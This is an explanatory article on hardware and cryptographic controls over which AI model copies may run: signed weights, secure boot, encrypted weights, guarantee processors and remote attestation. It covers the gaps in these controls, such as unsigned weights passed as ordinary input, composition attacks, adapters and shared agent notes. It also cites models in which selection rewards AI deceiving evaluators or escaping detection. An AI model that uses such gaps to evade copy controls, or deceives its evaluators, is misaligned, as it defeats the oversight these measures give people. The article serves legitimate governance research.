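# Signed weights and trusted hardware as a means of controlling which AI copies may run

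## What is copy authority, and why would an AI population need it?

Copy authority is the power to decide which AI models may run, and in how many copies. One proposed way to exercise it is to build chips that start a model only if its file carries a valid digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Every running copy would then come from a version the key holder had approved. Makers of phones and game consoles already control ordinary software in roughly this way. With AI, the stakes would grow with the size of the population and would be highest in an AI civilization, a society in which AI systems do all the work, including making hardware and governing.

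### A model is a file

An AI model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. They are stored on disk as an ordinary file. An instance is one running copy of the model. All instances of a model share the same weights, but each has its own inputs and working memory. The master version is the stored set of weights from which authorized instances start.

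Anyone who has a model's weights file and suitable chips can start an instance. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, listed only two things a thief would still need after taking the weights of a leading model. One was the computing power to run it, which cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The other was the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. Training, by comparison, had cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights of such models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, but RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

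Weights are also easier to control because they are a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, contrasts weights, which an organisation can keep on guarded servers, with the know-how behind them, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Guarding the file does not stop somebody who has the know-how and enough chips from training a different model, so copy authority has to cover the chips as well.

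Copying is so fast that whoever decides what gets copied could quickly change the make-up of an entire AI population, which makes control over copying more than a matter of preventing theft. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware for as long as its output pays for it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. An operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition.

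### What spreads when copies can vary

If people or AI systems can alter copies, and the altered copies can be copied in turn, the population could evolve by natural selection. Biologists hold that this requires variation, some retention of traits between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that AI agents meet these conditions: they differ in algorithms and data, developers adapt them from earlier versions, and the more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving ones are likelier to replace the rest. The conditions can hold whatever the agents value. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run".

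*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) warns that agents that need electricity to copy themselves would start competing with humans for it, and that selection for the number of copies could turn such an agent into something like a computer virus that adapts. The warning covers agents that replicate on their own, not present language models, which the paper considers essentially helpful.

The underlying arithmetic is short. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, restates a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Let f be the fitness of a type, here the factor by which it multiplies in each round. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, then from one round to the next

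mean f rises by Var(f) / mean f,

where Var(f), the variance, measures how much fitness differs across the population. Take a population in which half the members double each round and the other half triple. Mean fitness is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.1 to 2.6, and it goes on rising towards 3 as the faster half crowds out the slower. Any other trait moves too, in proportion to its covariance with fitness. A value that happens to go along with fast copying becomes common, and it makes no difference whether anyone would have endorsed it.

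Copy authority is meant to reduce the variance in the formula to zero. If every instance comes from one master version and no altered instance can be copied, selection has no differences to act on. In animals, only reproductive cells pass on genes, so offspring don't inherit a mutation in a skin cell. Under copy authority, running instances would be like skin cells, able to learn and change but not to pass those changes on to later copies.

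In Harris's model, the fittest AI systems do not inevitably take over. AI systems that design their successors make large, directed changes, unlike the small random changes in DNA, and he models this as a branching tree in which no design ever recurs. Fitness can fall forever in such a tree, for instance if each program designs a single successor that does slightly worse than itself. Harris has to make two assumptions to prove that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The second assumption looks easy to satisfy for software, which can be copied exactly with little effort, but copy authority would make it false for every unapproved program.

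In Harris's model, humans cannot choose which successors an AI designs, but they choose which ones receive computing resources, and that choice is the fitness function. Copy authority of this kind redirects selection towards whatever the approvers reward. If deceiving the human evaluators gets a program more resources than its real capability alone would, the model predicts that both capability and deception will increase. Harris suggests tying reproduction to objective tests instead of human judgment. A mild form of this pressure already exists, because models with high benchmark scores attract more use and funding and so leave more descendants (*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, 2026).

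*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a simple model of how tight the control needs to be. Each AI instance could produce m offspring. Humans try to identify the self-directed instances, which pursue their own ends, and cut their offspring by a share π. Aligned instances lose a share c of their offspring because they behave well. With perfect identification, the aligned type spreads faster whenever π is larger than c. If a share ε of the self-directed instances goes undetected, their growth factor becomes m[1 − (1 − ε)π], and the penalty has to be heavier. With c at 10% and ε at 30%, π has to exceed about 14%, and more than that if evaluators also penalise some aligned instances by mistake. Imperfect control may therefore be enough when good behaviour reduces offspring only slightly. However, the model also includes heritable "display" and "escape" types, and a penalty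 gives both something to gain.

### Staffing a society from tested copies

The case for copying from approved versions predates today's AI models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) makes it for emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. The argument depends little on the software imitating a brain, so it also applies to any mind that can be saved, tested and copied.

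In Shulman's scenario, an operator saves the state of an emulation, then puts copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, while watching the software directly, until the emulation's loyalties are clear. The operator can then copy the saved state billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force whose members all share the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so each copy works for a short time before a fresh copy of the same state replaces it. There could be as many of these officials as there are other residents. Shulman saw that this system would serve a liberal constitution and a permanent tyranny equally well, and he thought that rival states could use it to police treaties through joint monitoring teams.

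The reason for wanting copy authority is competition. In an open market, owners would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of the hardware they run on. Even a slightly more productive lineage could then outbid the others for computers. Owners would therefore adopt alterations that raise output at some risk of insanity or changed values, because those who held back would be priced out. Unlicensed copying makes matters worse, because the extra copies of an improved emulation drive down its wages, and whoever paid for the improvement earns little from it.

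Shulman relies on loyalty to prevent excess copying. Members of what he calls a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to be deleted for shared aims, would choose not to do it. Signed weights would provide a physical check, which matters if nobody can be sure of that loyalty. They would also protect the weakest point of his scheme, the saved state. If a police force is restored from the same file every day, anyone who swaps that file changes the entire force.

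Shulman returned to the subject with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a much longer work from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With such AI, they argue, an institution could store a detailed account of its goals without loss, build AI systems that pursue those goals faithfully, and, if most of the world's economic and military powers backed it, last for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

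Error correction can protect stored data from random damage. If an archive keeps several copies of some data and takes the majority reading, the chance that random damage corrupts the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computation can be protected similarly. A calculation of w steps needs on the order of w log w steps to hold the error rate constant, which is practical even for enormous w. Biological diseases evolve because DNA and RNA copying sometimes goes wrong, and digital copying can bring that source of variation close to zero. In a well-run AI population, most altered copies would therefore come from deliberate modification or from what instances learn while working.

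Learning is the harder problem, since an AI's goals may shift as it gathers facts and adjusts its habits of thought. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution often reset its systems to a well-tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and start fresh copies of the original to judge difficult cases. They are more confident about storage and a dominant institution's ability to defend itself than about alignment and preventing drift. On those last two, they know of no decisive objection but cannot rule out every source of change. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will or should build one, and they note that constant resetting would raise severe ethical problems if the systems have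 moral status.

Their argument assumes copy authority. They write that aligned systems need not outperform unaligned ones, because a dominant institution could prevent the use of the unaligned ones, but they do not specify how. When they consider how outsiders might bring down such an institution, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, in particular whether a world with centralised power is open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive. A master version shared by billions of instances is a clear example of such centralisation.

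### Five demands

"Only authorized masters are ever instantiated" combines five requirements, and a mechanism can meet some of them while failing the others.

| Demand | What has to hold | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The weights that start are the approved ones | Somebody changes a few numbers in the master file the night before a million instances start from it |
| Exclusivity | Nothing else runs | A group trains its own model and runs it on chips that check nothing |
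| Number | No more copies run than the permit allows | An operator with permission for a thousand instances starts a million from the genuine file |
| Confidentiality | Nobody can take the file away | An employee carries the weights to a data centre abroad |
| Freshness | Withdrawn versions no longer run | An operator brings back last year's version, which the developer withdrew over a dangerous flaw |

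Bostrom and Shulman give political reasons for controlling the number of copies. If a factory can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. A universal basic income likewise becomes unaffordable if the recipients can multiply at will. Confidentiality also matters, they observe, because much of a state's wealth might consist of the skills embodied in a set of digital minds, and a single act of piracy could steal it.

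Exclusivity is the most intrusive of the five demands. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware able to run digital minds, including privately owned computers. Meeting this demand would also do the most to ease the other four. A stolen file is much less useful to a thief if no chip will run it without permission, but if many chips are unchecked, security depends on the file never leaking.

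All five can hold while the population still behaves badly. The approvers may have approved weights with a hidden flaw, or an instance with genuine weights may change because of what it reads and remembers. Testing and frequent resets address those problems. Control over copying only ensures that the version that starts is the one that was tested.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

Comparing hashes is a way to check whether a file of several terabytes is the approved one without comparing every number. A hash is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Two parties whose hashes match can therefore be confident that they hold identical weights.

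A hash alone doesn't show who approved a file. To show this, the approver uses a pair of keys, two large numbers that a program generates together. The approver keeps one key secret and publishes the other, and no practical computation can derive the secret key from the public one. To sign a master version, the approver computes its hash and combines the hash with the secret key to produce a digital signature, which is sent with the file. A chip that receives both computes the file's hash again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches it. A match means that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file, so the check fails if anyone has altered the weights or signed them with another key.

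A signature on its own meets only one of the five demands, authenticity. It cannot stop a chip that does not check signatures from running unsigned files. It is also as easy to copy as the file, so it does not limit the number of copies. Signing does not encrypt the weights, so a thief can still read them. The signature on a withdrawn version also remains mathematically valid for as long as the public key stays in use.

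An attacker who can replace the public key stored in a machine, or the program that does the authenticity check, can make the machine accept any weights. A second program could check the first, but then the second would need checking too. Designers end this chain of checks with a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system cannot check and must assume works correctly.

In its glossary entry on *roots of trust*, the US standards institute NIST defines the term as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." Its project page *Roots of Trust* says that many protections run in software that depends on further layers of software, and a flaw in any layer can undo them, so designers look for a small, highly reliable base. *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the relevant standards, describes a component, often a separate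 chip, that stores keys away from the main software and starts a chain of checks when the machine switches on. It also says that the machine starts only once the root has confirmed that no malicious code is present. A signature check can't guarantee that, because it shows who approved the code, and an approver can be mistaken or dishonest.

ISO/IEC 11889, the international standard for one widely used security chip, defines a root of trust more bluntly, as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". AKIT's *root of trust* reproduces this definition in an Estonian glossary of information security. In a population of signed AI instances, a corrupted root could go on approving altered weights while every check that depends on it still passed.

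## How could a chip be made to run only signed weights?

Some publishers already sign the models they release, and AI chips already check signatures on their own low-level code. The hard part is combining these practices so that a chip computes only with weights that carry an approved signature.

### Signing a model

A large model is usually a bundle of files, many of which hold the weights, while others hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments the model works on. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing such bundles. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A signing program computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and puts the signature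 in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. To verify the model, a user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the single signature.

Size is no great obstacle to checking a model every time it starts. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. SHA-256 has to work through a file in order, because each step uses the result of the one before. If one processor core hashes a gigabyte per second, a single terabyte file would take it 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the publisher splits the weights into 100 files of 10 gigabytes, 100 cores can hash one file each and finish in 10 seconds, provided the storage can deliver 100 gigabytes per second. The manifest then needs only 100 hashes of 32 bytes each, about 3 kilobytes in all.

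Changing even one bit of the weights makes the check fail. If each byte stores a whole number between −128 and 127, flipping the top bit of a weight of 3 turns it into −125. With only one weight changed, the model may well answer as before, but the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. Harmless changes also fail the check. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing the example model to four bits per weight shrinks it to 500 gigabytes and changes every file, so the quantized version needs its own signature. So does a fine-tuned version, one that somebody has trained a little further, even if few weights have changed. Because hashes don't measure how different two models are, the approver has to test and sign each variant separately.

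The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One is a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not how Meta trained the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way of signing without a long-lived secret key. The training system obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and a log records the signing, so a company can notice if an employee signs a model in its name.

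OpenSSF intends people to check the signature whenever they upload a model to a catalogue, deploy it in an application or build another model from it, but nothing forces them to. Sigstore lets users decide whether to run the check themselves or trust the catalogue. Model signing protects people who want the genuine weights, but copy authority also has to stop people who want to run something else.

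### From the power switch to the weights

The check therefore has to be placed where the machine's operator cannot remove it. The closest existing mechanism is secure boot, a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it.

When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after manufacture. That program checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware, using a public key that the maker fixed in the chip. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the next piece. In a chip built for copy authority, the sequence would continue up to the loader, the program that copies weights into memory. The loader would carry the approver's public key and use it to check the signature on the manifest. It would then hash each weights file and start the model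 only if the signature was valid and the hashes matched those in the manifest.

Each layer depends on those below it. A government or a developer might sign the weights, but whoever holds the key to the lowest layer, normally the chip's maker, would ultimately control what runs, because they could sign a loader that checks nothing.

The chip also needs a way to reject withdrawn versions, since their signatures remain valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the method used for firmware, called rollback protection. The chip runs firmware only if the firmware's version number is higher than a number stored in secure memory. The same method could work for weights. If version 7 of a model turned out to be dangerous, an update could raise the stored number to 7, and the chip would then load version 8 but not version 7. The stored number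 must only go up, or an operator could reset it. A chip that never receives the update would still accept version 7, so chips must also stop working when they miss an update.

Some chips already on sale include parts of this chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for controlling AI through hardware and notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture and checks the signature on its firmware at start-up.

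In a typical server, an ordinary processor called the host runs the operating system and sends programs and weights to the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the model's arithmetic. The operator controls the host and can delete any check that runs there. Moving the check to the accelerator solves this only if the accelerator computes the hash after the weights have arrived in memory and the host has lost access to that memory. Otherwise the host could alter the weights between the check and their use.

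### Refusing unsigned weights, or locking up the approved ones

Designers could build chips that refuse to compute with unsigned weights. To protect against a different group of people, the developer could instead encrypt the master copy of the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt it.

A chip that checks for a valid signature before running weights can block an unapproved model. To ensure that only approved models run, every chip able to run a capable model must have this check, because a model blocked on one chip will still run on any chip without it. The check also doesn't stop a thief from reading the weights.

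Chips that don't check signatures would remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new security hardware into all leading accelerator designs might take 1 to 4 years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful in developing the most advanced models, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer began in October 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for this work between mid-2030 and the second half of 2034. It would take longer if growth in chip production slowed. The old chips would still work after that. They might be too few or too slow to train a leading model, but running a finished model takes far less computing power.

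Encryption protects the master copy of the weights against theft. The developer encrypts the weights once with a random secret key. Every approved chip has its own public and private keys, and the private key never leaves the chip. The developer encrypts the random key separately for each approved chip, using that chip's public key. An approved chip can recover the random key, decrypt the weights internally and run the model, while other chips can't read the weights. For a terabyte of weights and 10,000 approved chips, the developer encrypts the weights once and the 32-byte random key 10,000 times.

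The running cost depends on how much traffic the chip has to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte, on an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Encrypting everything that it exchanges with neighbouring chips, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take

900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of that capacity. The slower connection to the wider network would take about 0.5%, and all traffic with the chip's own memory about 11%. They roughly guess that extra cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, and at 5% where regulations demand the hardware. By that standard, network encryption looks affordable and memory encryption would need dedicated circuits.

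Encryption keeps the weights confidential, but it doesn't stop an approved chip from running any unencrypted model that its owner loads. The weights also still need a signature, because every approved chip holds the same random key. A compromised chip could use that key to encrypt altered weights, and the other chips couldn't verify who produced them without a signature. A single leak of the decrypted weights also ends that confidentiality.

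Developers have commercial reasons to encrypt their weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that encryption would let companies run secret weights on hardware they do not own, such as a customer's servers. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have independently identified this kind of hardware protection as essential for their most capable models. A chip that refuses to run unsigned weights only restricts its buyer, so that approach would probably need the backing of a law, a treaty or a dominant manufacturer.

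One possible rule proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) would extend encryption to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computing. The model could leave the chips that trained it only in encrypted form, and only other chips with the same security hardware could decrypt it. The rule would not cover a model trained on chips without that hardware.

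### A chip receives arithmetic

A chip must recognise weights before it can refuse unsigned ones. Firmware is easy to recognise because it arrives as a file at a fixed point in the start-up sequence. A model reaches the accelerator as blocks of numbers, together with short programs called kernels that multiply and add them. The basic step of a language model is to multiply a matrix of weights W by a list of values x computed from the input, giving y = Wx. Weather simulations multiply matrices too, so this operation alone doesn't identify a language model. A large model is also split across many accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne observe that any one of them may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication.

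The chip cannot require a signature on every number, because the input x changes with every word the model processes. It also cannot distinguish the weights W from x by looking at the numbers alone. Their order in the multiplication doesn't identify them either, since xᵀWᵀ gives the same values as Wx, laid out as a row instead of a column. An operator could therefore feed an unsigned model's weights to the chip as ordinary input.

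One way to restrict a chip to signed weights is to let it run only signed code, and to make sure the only signed program for running models checks the weights' signature first. This would make the chip less flexible. A general-purpose multiplication kernel could not be approved, since it would also work on unsigned weights, and researchers with a new method would have to wait for someone to approve their kernels.

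*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, requires accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even when an attacker fully controls the host. It is named after RAND's Security Level 5, at which a system could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Accelerators must also check their own start-up and record the results for remote attestation, a signed statement in which hardware reports what software it has loaded. All other code on the accelerator must be signed too, down to individual kernels. The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host may read, and stores its keys where the host cannot reach them.

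The code-signing rule would make a facility refuse unsigned code, but it does not cover weights, because they are data. The draft protects weights with encrypted paths, so they stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and only the accelerator decrypts them.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of these rules. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depends on a trusted execution environment, a shielded region of the host's processor, for memory isolation and code checks, instead of handling them on the accelerator itself. Chip vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand. Existing chips have no defence against composition attacks, in which someone combines individually approved operations to leak data. A rule about weights would face the same problem, because a few approved building blocks may be enough to assemble an unapproved model.

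In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or engineers could fuse many kernels into one larger program and verify its behaviour as a whole. They leave open whether either would be practical for training and research, and whether suitable accelerators will exist by their target of 2028 or 2029. They urge AI companies to involve chipmakers at the design stage, because hardware features take years to develop.

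### Training runs on unsigned weights

Training changes the weights at every step. In its simplest form, the rule is

new weights = old weights − η × g,

where g is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step creates a set of weights that has never existed before, and the chip has to run it to compute the next step. Nobody can have tested or signed it in advance. If approval took one minute per step, a run of 100,000 steps would spend 69 days waiting. The training system could sign its own intermediate results automatically, but those signatures would show only that training had produced the weights.

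Chips used for training therefore need an exemption, and an exempt chip can also run a finished model. This is unavoidable with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the cluster has to run copies of the current, unsigned model throughout training.

The SL5 draft deals with this by physical confinement. Training, fine-tuning and every other operation that needs direct access to the protected weights take place in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. At one megabyte per second, the terabyte model from the earlier example would take more than eleven days to get out. The enclave limits where unsigned instances can run and how fast their weights can leave, but it does not stop them from running.

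Petrie and colleagues propose having the hardware supervise the training run. Each chip would issue signed receipts for the computing that went into every intermediate result, and a verifier could trace these back to the random numbers from which training began. The chips could block a run that went over a limit. They could also require automated tests at regular intervals and stop training a model that failed one. An approver would then have evidence of where the finished weights came from before signing them. One unsolved problem Petrie and colleagues mention is that a developer might disguise the results of work done elsewhere as training data.

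This kind of supervision requires a clear boundary between training a model and using it. Ansari warns that this boundary may become unreliable as fine-tuning grows more powerful and models gain more of their ability from extra computation during use. A system that kept updating its weights while it worked would have no finished version to sign. Its approvers would have to either forbid such updates or extend the training exemption to every chip that runs the system.

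### Changes that leave the weights alone

Operators can change how a model behaves without altering a single signed weight. One common method is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Take a matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. An adapter might consist of two thin matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, and the chip then computes

y = Wx + B(Ax).

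The adapter has 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the 100 million in W. It can achieve much of what a fine-tune does, yet the signature on W remains valid. A manifest can list an adapter like any other file, but the loader would then have to reject every adapter that isn't listed, which brings back the problem of recognising weights among other numbers.

Prompts are harder to control, because they are ordinary input. The same signed weights can act as a patient tutor under one set of instructions and help with a fraud under another. An approver can sign the standing instructions that precede every conversation, but nobody can sign text from users, web pages and other instances in advance.

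Many AI agents also keep notes in files and read them when they start later tasks. If instances can share these notes, a habit that one picks up can spread to thousands of others, even though their weights all have valid signatures. Shared memory would bring back the heritable differences that copy authority is meant to remove. Frequent replacement with fresh copies, as in Shulman's scheme, would prevent this only if the notes were erased too, and whatever the instance had learned would then be lost.

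### Hardware on the drawing board

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research to rank possible projects in AI security. A secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device built specifically to guard model weights against theft or misuse, came eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which runs software inside trusted execution environments, came fourth. It is further along because several chipmakers and cloud companies already sell it, but Gekker and colleagues see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. They also note that most current work protects models in use rather than in training.

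Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues give a much fuller design in their reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The design puts each AI chip, or a group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt, record or block it. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

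The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules that the guarantee processor enforces. One rule could be that the chip runs only signed weights. Another could require a firmware update every three months, for example. If the chip missed an update, the processor would block it until it received one, as rollback protection requires.

Placing the guarantee processor on the data path also helps it recognise models. Guarantee processors on different chips could compare the data passing between the chips and reconstruct a calculation that no single chip reveals. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could declare a calculation in advance, and the processors would then check the actual work against the declaration. Alternatively, the hardware could be accessible only through a software framework with a limited set of functions. Guarantee processors could feasibly check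 only samples of the work by recalculating it, because repeating the work of just one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

Engineers could build the guarantee processor into future AI chips. This would be the most secure option but would take the longest. Fitting it to existing servers, for instance by replacing the card that connects a server to the network, would be quicker. New firmware for existing chips would be quicker still, but would require the manufacturer's help. Software alone would be the fastest option. It could use trusted execution environments to produce records that are hard to fake, but it could not prevent a developer from running other software that keeps no records.

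The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. Companies have sealed small security chips in tamper-responsive cases for decades, but an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the case to remove it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They also expect determined groups will always find some chips without it.

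Licensing is simpler because the chip does not have to recognise a model. The chip periodically needs a new signed permit, and it slows down or stops without one. Ansari describes a design by Petrie that scatters thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. A block needs about 40,000 transistors to check a signature, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. In a related scheme from RAND, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

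A chip with a valid licence will run any weights, so simple licensing controls who can use the chip but not which AI copies they run. To control the copies too, an authority could write the hash of one master version into the licence, but the chip would then need to identify that version among the numbers it receives.

### How feasible is enforcement?

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-level scale. A mechanism is rated currently deployable if a production system or working prototype exists, near-term if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and speculative if there is no clear path to building it. The table gives the ratings for the enforcement mechanisms and how each might be used in a system of signed weights.

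| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Possible use for signed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers restrict access | Currently deployable | Providers refuse unapproved models in their own data centres |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term for outside limits on cluster size; speculative inside the chip | Makes very large unsigned models harder to run or train |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | Stops an unlicensed chip, whatever model it runs |
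| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Punishes owners who run unapproved weights |
| Export controls on chips | Currently deployable | Reduces the number of capable chips in some countries |
| Licences for large amounts of computing | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D in hardware | Ties each large training run to a permit |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for full production controls | Puts the check into every new chip |

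Everything in the table that works today is administrative and depends on companies and governments applying rules to people they can identify. The mechanisms that would act inside the chip still require research. For verification, Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term on existing commercial hardware, but as requiring R&D if it has to withstand a hostile state. Ansari also rates flexHEG as requiring R&D. Requiring several parties to sign before a large training run can begin is speculative and has no prototype.

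Ansari based these ratings on published descriptions, not tests of devices, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. None of the 20 mechanisms is just a chip that checks signatures on weights. Such a chip would need secure firmware, control over the programs it runs and protection against its own owner. Its rating could hardly be better than the ratings of those parts, which puts it at "requires R&D".

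Ansari also sees a deadline. One estimate in the review is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop controls inside the chip, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread enough, for a total of 5½ to 8 years. TSMC, Samsung and Intel now dominate production of advanced processors, so a rule that bound a few companies could reach almost every new chip. Ansari expects this concentration to weaken on roughly the same timescale as the development work. If it weakens first, many more manufacturers would have to agree before every new chip carried the check.

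## Can remote attestation show what is running, and how many copies?

Remote attestation can give a distant party good evidence of which model a machine has loaded. It gives almost no evidence of how many copies are running, so someone has to count them to enforce a limit. Chips that block unsigned weights still need research, but hardware that can attest to its software is already on sale.

### One exchange, step by step

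Suppose a regulator wants to check that a server in a distant data centre has loaded version 8 of a model and not version 7, which the developer has withdrawn. The regulator's computer, called the verifier, first sends the server a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before.

The server's processor has kept a record of its own start-up. As each piece of software loaded, the processor computed the piece's hash and combined it with the hashes of everything before it. The result is called the measurement. If h is the hash function, m the measurement so far and s the next piece of software, a typical rule is

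new m = h(m, h(s)).

Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final measurement. The processor uses its attestation key, a secret key inside the chip, to sign the measurement and the nonce together. It then sends back the signed statement with a certificate from the chip's maker confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The verifier then makes three checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets them out for a system that scores research proposals. The signature must trace back to the maker's certificate, so a forger needs a certified key. The measurement must match one on an approved list, so altered software fails. The nonce must be the one the verifier has just sent, because otherwise the server could resend an old statement from when it was still running the approved version.

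In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used attestation on Amazon's cloud to prove that an AI agent had passed its answers through a safety filter. Producing a signed statement took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. Each statement included a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer, so that anyone checking it could detect if the answer was later swapped. To test the checks, they altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks caught every change.

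### What the signature proves

If every check passes, the verifier knows that somebody with a certified key stated, after receiving the nonce, that the machine had loaded particular software, but the verifier still does not know what the machine is doing.

Only a genuine chip should hold the key, but a thief who extracted the key could sign the same statement about any machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) observes that attestation shifts trust rather than removing the need for it. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the chipmaker's certificates and the verifier's independence.

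The nonce shows that the statement is recent, but the software may have been loaded weeks earlier. A measurement taken at start-up also stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw to change the program in memory.

The measurement also may not include the weights, because operators often download them separately after the measured software has started. The attestation then proves that the right program is serving a model, but not which model it is. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* points out that the model file has to be part of the measured state, and that not all operators do this engineering today.

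*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working deployment that closes this gap. Its builders write the hashes of the approved weights, tokenizer and settings into the software image that attestation covers. At start-up, a loader hashes the downloaded files and lets the serving program load the model only if the hashes match. Swapped weights fail this check, and editing the list of hashes changes the measurement. The verifier has to examine the loader's code once, and can then rely on it to identify the weights.

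Attestation can also cover the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. According to Bicakci, Microsoft's Azure cloud runs a confidential AI service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

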